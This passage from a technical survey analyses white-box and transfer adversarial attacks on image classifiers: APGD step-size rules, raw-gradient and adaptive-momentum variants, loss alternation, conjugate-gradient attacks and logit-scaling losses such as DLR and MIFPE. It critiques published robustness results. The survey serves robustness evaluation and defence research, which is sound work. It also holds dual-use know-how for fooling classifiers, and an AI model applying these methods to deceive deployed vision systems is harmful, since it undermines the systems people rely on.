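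One remedy is to take several larger steps first, then return to the clean image and restart the attack with the accumulated momentum. This made directions more consistent in the early iterations and raised transfer success against defended models by an average of 6.4% over the best earlier method. The preliminary steps require extra gradient computations. The evidence concerns transfer, so it does not establish greater white-box strength.

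The higher cosine is partly a product of the averaging itself. Suppose all the gradients have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, so that they share no common direction. With μ = 1, the cosine between successive momentum vectors after t and t + 1 iterations is still

$$\cos(m^t, m^{t+1}) = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}}$$

The reported cosine similarity is 0.71 between the first and second vectors and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth. These values appear to describe accumulated momentum. If so, they show that the steps became steadier, but they are weak evidence about the underlying input gradients.

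Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for consistency. To first order, if two gradients agree, a step based on one also raises the loss at the input where the attack computed the other. This explains why old gradients can be useful, but it does not guarantee that a steadier attack will reach a higher loss, as the overshoot to 0.75 in the one-dimensional example shows.

### How APGD shrinks its steps

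APGD combines a weaker form of momentum with a step size that depends on progress. Croce and Hein designed it to need no tuning beyond the number of iterations. For an ℓ∞ attack, each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous movement:

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

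Here Π is the projection into the set of permitted images. The momentum comes from the image's actual movement instead of a sum of gradients, and it fades quickly. If a pixel's gradient changes sign at every iteration and no limit restricts the pixel, its value ends up moving back and forth by 0.6 of the step size instead of the full step. Momentum reduces this oscillation but doesn't stop it, so the step size must also shrink.

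The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ε ball. APGD then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which become more frequent as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the previous checkpoint.
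- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Early large steps explore the ball, and later small steps refine the best point. Over 100 iterations, seven halvings can take effect, which would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/64.

Both conditions depend on the loss and not on the direction of the gradient, which suits the two-coordinate example. While y is still rising, the loss increases at every iteration, so the rule keeps the step size unchanged even though x keeps reversing. Once y reaches its limit, the loss rises in only half of the iterations, so the rule halves the step size. A rule based on the sign-flip rate would not distinguish between the two phases.

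Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, each using one of three fixed step sizes with or without momentum, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than all six versions on 32 models. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the version of PGD that most often did best.

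Results for individual models show how much each change contributed:

| Model | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 44.83% | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images | 61.86% | 61.79% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 90.88% | 90.29% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
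| CIFAR-10, "feature scattering" defence | 66.79% | 66.50% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

These white-box tests use defended models, so an attack has room to improve. On the first two models, momentum alone lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and full APGD lowered it by less than 0.4. The gains were larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

On the feature-scattering model, however, the crudest version of PGD, with steps as wide as the ball, did best by a large margin. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, so very large steps succeed by acting as a partly guided random search. Some attacks deliberately change direction to gain a similar advantage.

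The choice of loss mattered more than the optimiser. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits, average robust accuracy under APGD fell from 54.00% to 48.53%. With either loss, the gap between APGD and the version of PGD that was usually best was less than two percentage points. They recorded the loss and robust accuracy but not the gradient's direction, so the experiments show that APGD is a somewhat stronger attack, but not that steadier gradients are the reason. APGD has since become a common optimiser in tests of segmentation attacks.

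### The dispute over APGD's advantage

Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is generally stronger than PGD. They ran both attacks on seven CIFAR models. PGD ran for up to 500 iterations, stopping early if it found a cycle, while APGD ran for 500 iterations with five random restarts. PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five models, by 7 to 12 percentage points on four of them.

One of these four is the CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabelled images, which Croce and Hein had also tested at the same ε. The PGD results are close, at 62.02% and 61.86%, but for APGD Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, whereas Croce and Hein found 61.47%. The lower figure is the tighter bound on robust accuracy, so APGD can do much better on this model than it did in the later test. The gap is more likely due to a difference in how the later study ran APGD than to a weakness in the algorithm, although the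 study does not identify such a difference.

Doldo and colleagues' stronger objection to the original comparison is that Croce and Hein gave PGD five runs of 100 iterations, some of which may have spent many iterations in cycles. Restarting PGD as soon as it enters a cycle would use the same computation better. The small gains from such restarts suggest that using them would narrow APGD's advantage without changing the results much. On four of five ImageNet models, plain PGD with 1,000 iterations came within one percentage point of a stronger ensemble of attacks.

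### Signs or raw gradients

An attack can also address oscillation by dropping the sign function, so that steps shrink with the gradient. On the loss −(x − 0.37)², moving by 0.25 times the gradient halves the distance to the maximum at every iteration. But the multiplier has to suit the loss. With a multiplier of 1, an attack that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 0.74 forever.

Raw gradients have usually performed worse than their signs under the ℓ∞ limit. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the projection. Suppose ε = 0.03 and a strong gradient pushes one perturbation value to 0.05. Projection returns it to 0.03. If the next gradient moves the value by −0.01, it falls to 0.02, however strong the earlier push was.

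Their method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden copy of the perturbation that may exceed the limit. It computes each gradient at the projected image but adds it to the hidden copy:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(x + \Pi_\varepsilon(\delta^t), y)$$

In this formula, x is the clean image, δ is the hidden perturbation, and Π_ε limits each value of δ to between −ε and ε. In the example, the hidden value falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and the projected value stays at 0.03. Because δ starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of all past gradients, so one weak gradient in the opposite direction cannot cancel a long series of earlier ones. This accumulation resembles momentum with μ = 1, but RGD also retains the gradients' sizes.

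On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, seven steps gave the following results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Perturbation values at the ε limit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with signs | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with raw gradients | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Yang and colleagues argue that sign steps help PGD because they move more perturbation values to the boundary. They support this with a theorem for a small network with one hidden layer, which gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step. The bound grows with the size of the change in the perturbation, but a larger bound does not mean a larger rise, since a big step in the wrong direction also satisfies it. In their own results, RGD beat PGD with fewer values at the boundary, so which values are there and what signs they have must matter too.

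In 19 white-box comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, seven-step RGD always matched or beat seven-step PGD, by at most 1.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size of each attack separately, which RGD particularly needs because input gradients are so small. The candidate multipliers ranged from 1 to more than 10,000. RGD's advantage shrank as the number of steps rose to 20. Replacing the first two updates of a 100-step APGD attack with RGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points. RGD therefore seems most useful when an attack has only a few iterations.

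The gains in transfer were larger. With ε = 8/255 and ten steps on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, PGD's images fooled a separate DenseNet-121 65.7% of the time, compared with 79.7% for RGD's. On the ResNet-50 itself, RGD succeeded slightly less often than PGD (98.2% against 98.8%). Yang and colleagues measured attack success and the share of values at the boundary, but not gradient stability, so it is unknown whether RGD's gradients changed direction less often.

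### Adaptive step sizes for each pixel

The sign of a number is the number divided by its own absolute value. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, use this fact to treat PGD as an attack in which every pixel has its own step size, set entirely by the current gradient. They propose using a longer history instead. Their attack, AdaMI, divides the momentum of each pixel i by a running average of its past size:

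$$v_i^{t+1} = \beta v_i^t + (1-\beta)\left(m_i^{t+1}\right)^2, \qquad x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \alpha_t\frac{m_i^{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_i^{t+1}}}$$

Dong and colleagues use the same momentum m. A projection follows each update, and a tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero. The v values form the diagonal of the "adaptive matrix" in the paper's title. If β = 0, the update uses no history and becomes an ordinary sign step.

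When β is above zero, AdaMI takes smaller steps at pixels where opposing gradients have begun to cancel. Suppose a pixel's momentum has recently had a typical size of 0.04, so v = 0.0016, and now falls to 0.01. With β = 0.9, AdaMI takes a step of about 0.26α, while a sign attack would still take a full step. APGD instead uses one step size for the whole image and changes it only at checkpoints.

Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave, as in the one-dimensional example here, and the step size and momentum factor both decrease over time. Fixed sign steps have no such guarantee. However, the proof applies to the average of all the images the attack visits, while the attack returns the last one. Tao and colleagues also assume that the loss is concave inside the ε ball because the ball is small, but a neural network's loss is not generally concave even there. The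 theorem is therefore a reason to try AdaMI, but it does not guarantee a stronger attack.

The experiments mainly test transfer. Tao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ten iterations and ε = 8/255. The momentum attack of Dong and colleagues and AdaMI both fooled it every time, so the results again can't show which is stronger in the white-box setting. When transferred to Inception v3, the momentum attack succeeded 36.8% of the time and AdaMI 38.4%. APGD succeeded only 20.8% of the time, about the same as an iterative sign attack without momentum, so an attack designed for white-box strength does not necessarily transfer well.

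In a white-box test on an ensemble of three undefended models, AdaMI raised the attack success rate from 97.5% to 98.2% on Inception v3, from 95.7% to 96.6% on Inception v4 and from 93.1% to 96.2% on Inception-ResNet v2. Tao and colleagues also report that AdaMI's loss improved faster.

They call AdaMI more stable, meaning that its success rate varies less as the number of iterations changes. They did not measure how much the gradient's direction changed. On the ResNet-34, AdaMI's images also differed more from the originals, as the Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of image similarity, rose from 30.3 to 34.6. Part of AdaMI's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes within the same ε limit, and the same may be true of the original momentum attack.

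## Attacks that change direction on purpose

Momentum and shrinking steps make an attack's path steadier, but other attacks deliberately change direction. They do this because the loss may have many local maxima inside the ε ball, and a steady gradient can lead every run to the same one. If that maximum is too low to fool the model, more iterations will not help, but a more varied path might reach a higher one.

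### A steady gradient that fails

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate the problem with a linear model that sorts points (a, b) into three classes. Its logits are

$$z_1 = 0.3a - 0.3b, \qquad z_2 = a - 0.01b, \qquad z_3 = -0.25a + 0.75b$$

The point (−0.45, −0.8) belongs to class 1, and its logits are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488. The attack maximises the margin loss, also known as the CW loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

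$$L = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Class 2 is the runner-up, so the gradient is (0.7, 0.29), and PGD moves in that direction to the edge of the permitted ball. Class 2 is still the runner-up there, so the gradient is the same and the attack stays where it is. The cosine between successive gradients is 1 throughout, but the attack fails. It would have succeeded by heading for class 3, whose region is 0.5 away, compared with 0.72 for class 2. The gradient of cross-entropy includes both wrong classes, and it leads PGD to class 3. (Antoniou and colleagues give a limit of 0.4, which is too small to reach either class with these numbers, but the example works with a limit of 0.6.)

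### Random restarts

The simplest way to vary the path is to run the attack again from a random point. In the example, class 3 is the runner-up at just under half of the points in the ball, and the margin loss leads PGD to class 3 from any of those points, so a few restarts would almost certainly succeed.

On real models, the gains from restarts are usually small. Antoniou and colleagues ran their strongest attack on 15 CIFAR-10 models, once from the clean image and then from five random starts. The additional runs lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points. Doldo and colleagues also found small gains when they restarted PGD after each cycle.

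Restarts can weaken an attack if they split a fixed number of iterations. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, divided 100 iterations of their own attack into one, two or five runs. On all six models they tested, five short runs left robust accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher than one long run.

Random starts may also be less varied than they seem. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, point out that random perturbations are chosen without using the model under attack, so two starting images can differ at every pixel and still produce nearly the same logits. Their alternative, Output Diversified Sampling, picks a random direction in logit space and uses gradient steps to push the model's output that way, so that the starting points produce different outputs. Mądry and colleagues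 found that PGD reaches very similar losses from different random starts, but those runs may have varied too little to reveal a higher maximum elsewhere.

### Switching the loss during a run

Antoniou and colleagues vary the loss instead of the starting point. Their attack divides the iterations into two or three equal stages and uses a different loss in each. Each stage starts from the previous stage's last image. The losses are cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, which divides the margin by another gap between logits. Otherwise the attack is plain PGD, taking 100 sign steps of ε/4 from the clean image.

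Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss after 50 iterations beat 100 iterations with either loss alone on all 25 defended models tested. Compared with the better single loss, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, probably because the two losses are so similar.

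Antoniou and colleagues also compared other ways to combine cross-entropy and the margin loss. The table gives robust accuracy for two of the CIFAR-10 models, with 100 total iterations per attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 52.24% | 62.09% |
| Margin loss only | 52.59% | 60.86% |
| Better of two weighted sums | 51.59% | 60.85% |
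| Two separate runs of 50 iterations, one per loss | 50.75% | 60.18% |
| Margin loss, then cross-entropy | 50.95% | 60.27% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin loss | 50.29% | 60.00% |

The separate runs both start from the clean image, and an image counts as fooled if either run succeeds. Across the 15 CIFAR-10 models, these runs account for about 0.77 points of the 1.05-point gain. So most of the gain comes from using two losses that fail on different images, and only about 0.28 points come from continuing where the first loss stopped.

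The order of the losses also matters, since starting with cross-entropy was better on all 15 models. Xie and colleagues compared the gradients and found that cross-entropy raises the logits of all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss raises only the largest of these logits. Starting with cross-entropy may therefore help by keeping several classes as possible targets before the margin loss concentrates on one.

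Antoniou and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to a wider search, citing the jump in distance between successive images when the loss changes. This is weak evidence, because a new loss reverses some of the gradient's signs, and a sign step can then move those pixels by the full step size whether or not the new direction helps the attack.

Xie and colleagues tested the alternating attack on 29 more recent models, again with 100 iterations. It beat PGD with cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss on every model. However, MIFPE, a single loss designed to limit floating-point errors, came within 0.2 points of the alternating attack on 28 of the 29. Alternation may therefore work mainly by compensating for defects in the individual losses, some of which a better loss can correct without switching. *MOS-Attack* (2025) instead optimises several losses at once over a set of adversarial examples,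 and searches automatically for small groups of losses that work well together.

### The conjugate-gradient attack

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, vary the direction while keeping the same loss. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) adapts a standard method for solving linear equations and optimising smooth functions. Each search direction s combines the current gradient g with the previous search direction:

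$$y^t = g^{t-1} - g^t, \qquad \beta^t = -\frac{\langle g^t, y^t\rangle}{\langle s^{t-1}, y^t\rangle}$$

$$s^t = g^t + \beta^t s^{t-1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(s^t)\right)$$

ACG uses the gradient as its first search direction and sets β to zero when the denominator is zero. It chooses the step size α by the same rule as APGD.

The update resembles momentum, but β changes at every iteration and can be negative. The formula makes s perpendicular to the latest change in the gradient. On a quadratic loss, a step along s therefore leaves the slope along the previous search direction unchanged, so it does not undo earlier progress. ACG loses this guarantee because it uses only the signs of s and projects the result. It can also step against the gradient.

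Suppose the gradient at two input values is (3, 1) at the first iteration and (2, 0.9) at the second. PGD raises both values twice. For ACG, β is −0.67 and the second search direction is about (−0.02, 0.23), so its second step lowers the first value and raises the second. To first order, this step lowers the loss, since −2 + 0.9 is negative. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is above 0.99, so the reversal comes from the update rule, not an unstable gradient.

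Negative values of β seem to be essential to ACG. They occurred in about 30% to 41% of iterations on three CIFAR-10 models. When Yamamura and colleagues replaced them with zero, ACG lost most or all of its advantage over APGD.

The main comparison ran ACG and APGD on 64 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. Both attacks used the margin loss and five runs of 100 iterations. ACG had the higher attack success rate (100% minus robust accuracy) on 63 models. The gap was usually below one percentage point, but on a WideResNet-28-4 trained with the MMA method, ACG reached 55.77% and APGD 49.67%. On about three quarters of the models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD, with nearly the same computation per iteration.

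*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, found that ACG sometimes varies too little. In some iterations the size of β reached about 500, so the old search direction outweighed the new gradient and ACG nearly repeated its last step. The revised attack, ReACG, recalculates β from gradients scaled to length 1 when β is too large. It also delays the first possible halving of the step size from iteration 22 to iteration 43 in a run of 100.

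ReACG left the lowest robust accuracy on 25 of 30 models with the margin loss and 100 iterations, but it improved on ACG by at most 0.34 points. On typical CIFAR models, ACG was stronger than ReACG at 400 iterations or more. APGD beat both on three models, all of which combine two networks.

Xie and colleagues did not reproduce ACG's advantage. On six CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was 0.04 to 0.11 points higher under ACG than under APGD with the margin loss. The ACG result for a seventh model is identical to another model's and is probably a copying error. They do not state which loss ACG used, so their results do not clearly refute the advantage, but ACG's usual lead is small enough for such details to matter.

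### Telling exploration from oscillation

A low cosine between successive steps can mean that an attack is exploring the ball or that it is stepping back and forth over one ridge. The distance between successive images does not distinguish these cases, because an attack that alternates between two distant points also takes long steps.

For this reason, Yamamura and colleagues examine the last ten images together. Their Diversity Index treats the images as points and joins every pair that lies within a distance θ. For each point, they calculate the share of pairs of its neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. The average share is the clustering coefficient C(θ), and the index is

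$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M \left(1 - C(\theta)\right)d\theta$$

where M is the largest distance between two permitted images. Tight clusters make C close to 1 and the index close to 0. If repeat visits count as separate points, an attack that alternates between two images has an index of exactly 0, however long its steps are. On the models with the largest differences in success rate, ACG's index was higher than APGD's.

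The index measures how widely the images are spread, so a high value does not show that the attack keeps changing direction. Images along a steady path can also be widely spread, and even ten images at equal intervals along a straight line have an index above 0. Yamamura and colleagues did not measure the cosine between ACG's gradients.

On CIFAR-10, the runner-up class changed at least once during the attack for 42.47% of images under ACG, but for only 1.36% under APGD. The two attacks ended with different runner-up classes for 96.14% of the images that only ACG fooled, compared with 6.18% of the images that both fooled. This suggests that ACG's extra successes came from reaching classes that APGD never tried, as in the three-class example.

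An attack could switch repeatedly between two classes while it oscillates across the ridge where their logits are equal, so the number of different classes it tries is more informative than the number of switches. The 2024 study found that ReACG tried more different classes than ACG.

Yamamura and colleagues also tested when the variation is useful, by changing from one attack's search directions to the other's partway through a run. They used the MMA-trained model, on which ACG had its largest lead:

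| Search directions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| APGD's throughout | 49.67% |
| APGD's until the first halving of the step size, then ACG's | 50.85% |
| ACG's until the first halving, then APGD's | 55.77% |
| ACG's until the second halving, then APGD's | 55.84% |
| ACG's throughout | 55.77% |

ACG's directions were needed only while the steps were largest. After that, ordinary gradients worked equally well, which supports exploring first and converging later. This result comes from one model with an unusually large gap, so the best time to switch may differ for other models.

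Comparing steps more than one iteration apart can reveal useless variation directly, since steps two iterations apart match in a cycle like the one Doldo and colleagues measured. An exploring attack should instead reach new images and, in many cases, new runner-up classes. Its loss may fall for several iterations, so the best loss or success rate at the end of the run, after the attack has had time to converge, shows whether the exploration helped.

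## Rescaling a classifier's logits to keep the gradient usable

An attack needs a useful gradient at every step, whether it keeps its direction or varies it. If the model is very confident, the gradient may not be useful, because its values become too small for the computer to handle accurately. Dividing the logits by a constant solves this problem, but it also changes which wrong class the attack moves towards.

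### How confidence erases the gradient

The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the total probability of the wrong classes. The cross-entropy gradient therefore has a second form:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each term raises the logit of one wrong class relative to that of the true class, and its weight is the probability of that wrong class. Suppose the logits are 20, 0 and −2, and the first class is the true one. The table gives the probabilities before and after dividing the logits by a constant.

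| Logits divided by | True class | Nearest rival | Third class | Weight of nearest rival relative to third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.02 |

As in the earlier example with logits of 20, 0 and 0, single precision rounds p_y to 1, so the true class's coefficient, p_y − 1, becomes zero. The other two coefficients stay nonzero because single precision can store much smaller numbers on their own.

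The resulting gradient is nonzero but can have the wrong sign. Suppose raising one input value by a small amount raises the true class's logit by 0.5, the nearest rival's by 0.2 and the third class's by 0.1. This increases the true logit's margin over both others, so the attack should lower the value. Without the true class's term, the computed gradient is positive, and the attack raises the value instead.

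The whole gradient disappears only at much higher confidence. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that this happens in single precision when the two largest logits are about 103 apart. The limit is about 17 in half precision and 744 in double precision. Beyond it, the exponentials of all the wrong classes underflow, so the computer replaces them with zero.

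### What scaling does to the choice of rival

Dividing the logits by 10 restores all three coefficients, but it also makes the weights of the two wrong classes nearly equal. The nearer class had 7.4 times the weight of the other, and now it has only 1.2 times. Dividing by a larger number moves the attack towards the average of all the wrong classes, although one of them may be much easier to reach.

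Multiplying the logits does the opposite, making the nearest rival's term outweigh all the others. In exact arithmetic, the gradient's direction then approaches that of the margin loss, which uses only the true class and its nearest rival. The scale of the logits therefore controls how much the direction depends on the nearest rival rather than on the average of all rivals.

Neither extreme is always better. In the linear three-class example of Antoniou and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack succeeds because the loss gives the two rival classes similar weights, which leads the attack to class 3. If we multiply those logits by 100, class 2 begins with about 95 times the weight of class 3. The cross-entropy attack then moves towards class 2, as the margin-loss attack does, and fails.

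### Croce and Hein's experiment and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein tested how scaling affects a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every prediction unchanged. For each factor, they ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031 and recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero.

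Without scaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness. Using a better optimiser instead of rescaling helped little. On the full test set, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while APGD with a loss that avoids softmax lowered it to 41.16%.

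Yu and Xu later measured the gap between the two largest logits on the same defence and found values in the thousands, so dividing the logits by a modest factor may not be enough. If the gap is 10,000, dividing by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still far beyond the single-precision limit, while dividing by 1,000 leaves 10.

To avoid choosing a factor for each model, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

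$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. The loss becomes positive when the model misclassifies the image. For logits of 20, 0 and −2, the loss is −20/22, or −0.91. Dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change it.

However, the denominator can leave the true logit with very little of the gradient. In this example, the DLR gradient is −0.004 for the true logit, 0.045 for the nearest rival and −0.041 for the third class, so the attack mainly separates the two rivals and hardly lowers the true logit. The problem is worst when the true logit is far above rivals that are close together, as can happen with a very confident model.

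Croce and Hein also define a targeted version for a chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

The denominator includes a fourth class because without it, the loss would always be −1 when the third-ranked class was the target. APGD reduced the neural-level-sets model's accuracy to 44.50% with five runs of the untargeted loss, and to 41.16% with one run of the targeted loss for each of nine target classes.

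DLR lowered average robust accuracy under APGD from 54.00% to 48.53% in the comparison on 43 models. The margin loss lowered it to 49.46%, which is most of the improvement, even though its value depends on the scale of the logits. That dependence rarely matters when an attack uses only the gradient's signs. DLR's main advantage was that it failed badly less often. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

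### MIFPE: a new factor at every iteration

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and made the scaling automatic. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the current gap Δ between the two largest:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

Choosing T = 1 makes the scaled gap always 1. Backpropagation treats Δ as a constant, because otherwise the division would restore the gap to 1 every time and the attack could not raise the loss by closing it.

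MIFPE gives the nearest rival class more weight as the attack approaches success. For logits of 20, 0 and −2, it divides by 20, and the nearest rival has 1.1 times the weight of the other. If the attack brings the logits to 10.5, 10 and 8, the two rivals are still 2 apart, but MIFPE now multiplies the logits by 2, and the nearest rival has 55 times the weight. The attack therefore pushes the input toward several rivals at first and mostly toward one by the end. Antoniou and colleagues get a similar change by switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss, which may be why Xie and colleagues found the two attacks almost equally strong on most models.

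Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's strength to smaller rounding errors. They fixed the scaled gap at different values of T and attacked a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The attack was strongest near T = 1. They also calculated that the gradient's relative error in half precision was smallest near that value.

But another of their tests weakens this explanation. They repeated the attack in half, single and double precision, and accuracy followed a similar pattern each time, except for where underflow made the attack fail. Ordinary PGD also gave nearly the same result in all three. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. But if rounding errors were the main problem, double precision should have improved the results, because it makes those errors about four trillion times smaller than half precision does. The different weights on the rivals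 are a more likely explanation for this model.

The same doubt applies to images on which MIFPE fooled the classifier and cross-entropy did not. With cross-entropy, the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit fell almost to zero within a few iterations but never reached it. Yu and Xu blame rounding errors that grow near the boundary between classes. But when those two logits are almost equal, p_y is at most about 0.5, and the computer can represent 1 − p_y accurately. Cross-entropy may have stalled because it was still raising the logits of other wrong classes.

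They also varied the number of logits that contributed to the gradient and found that including more made the attack stronger. However, they did this by changing the scale until some exponentials underflowed, so the logits' relative weights changed along with their number.

### Yu's derivation of the scaling factor

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a theoretical basis for T. They write the scaling factor as c = t/Δ and ask which t minimizes the upper bound on the gradient's relative error.

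Take an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, so the true class still has the largest logit. Yu and colleagues order the logits from largest to smallest and expand the gradient in terms of the gaps between neighbours. The term that closes the gap between the true class and its nearest rival is

$$c\left(1 - p_1^{c}\right)\nabla_x\left(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1}\right)$$

where p₁ᶜ is the largest probability after scaling. They assume that the rounding error in this term is at most a fixed amount, 2⁻²³ in single precision. The relative error is then smallest when the term is largest. Scaling does not affect the gradient of the gap itself, so they maximise

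$$g(t) = c\left(1 - p_1^{c}\right), \qquad c = \frac{t}{\Delta}$$

If t is very small, c is close to zero. If t is very large, 1 − p₁ᶜ is close to zero. The maximum lies between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\,B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}$$

The formula does not give t* directly, because B and S also depend on t through c. Yu and colleagues overlook this dependence and treat the equation as linear in t, but one can solve it numerically. With two classes, t* is about 1.28. For logits of 20, 0 and −2, t* is about 1.40, so the logits are divided by 14. Both values are close to the T = 1 that Yu and Xu had chosen by experiment.

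The same reasoning covers the other stages of an attack:

| Type of attack | Stage | Quantity to maximise | Best t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Not yet successful | c(1 − p₁ᶜ) | The solution t* above |
| Untargeted | Successful | c·p₁ᶜ | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Not yet successful | c(p₁ᶜ − p_tᶜ), where p_tᶜ is the target's probability | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Successful | c(1 − p₁ᶜ) | The solution t* above |

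In the second and third cases, the quantity keeps growing with t, so the only limit is the point at which the probability of the true or target class underflows. Yu and colleagues set

$$t^* = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{\lambda\,(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2})}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_j}}\right\}$$

where π_j is the true class in an untargeted attack and the target in a targeted one, and λ is the underflow limit, about 103 in single precision. If π_j is in second place, t* is 103. The weights then concentrate almost entirely on the leading class and the class in question. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates t* before every iteration according to the logits and the stage.

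The derivation assumes that the rounding error is fixed. That is reasonable for p_y − 1 when p_y is near 1, but floating-point errors usually shrink as the number gets smaller. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits at both 0.001 and 1,000, so scaling up the whole gradient makes it more accurate only if it was close to underflow. Without a fixed error, a small t has no rounding penalty, and the derivation no longer gives a best value for t.

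Scaling also changes the relative weights of the rival classes. In one example that Yu and colleagues plot, a ten-class model gives the true class a logit of 3.8 and its three closest rivals 3.6, 2.5 and 1.7. Before scaling, 1 − p_y is 0.57, so rounding is not a problem. But t* is about 1.27, so scaling multiplies the logits by 6.4 and raises the nearest rival's weight from 3 times the next rival's to about 1,100 times. If T-MIFPE does better than cross-entropy on such an image, the change in weights is probably the reason.

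### How the losses compare

Yu and colleagues compared the losses on 30 defended models, using 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table gives robust accuracy for six of them. The last column, taken from RobustBench, shows robust accuracy under an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Ensemble |
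|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
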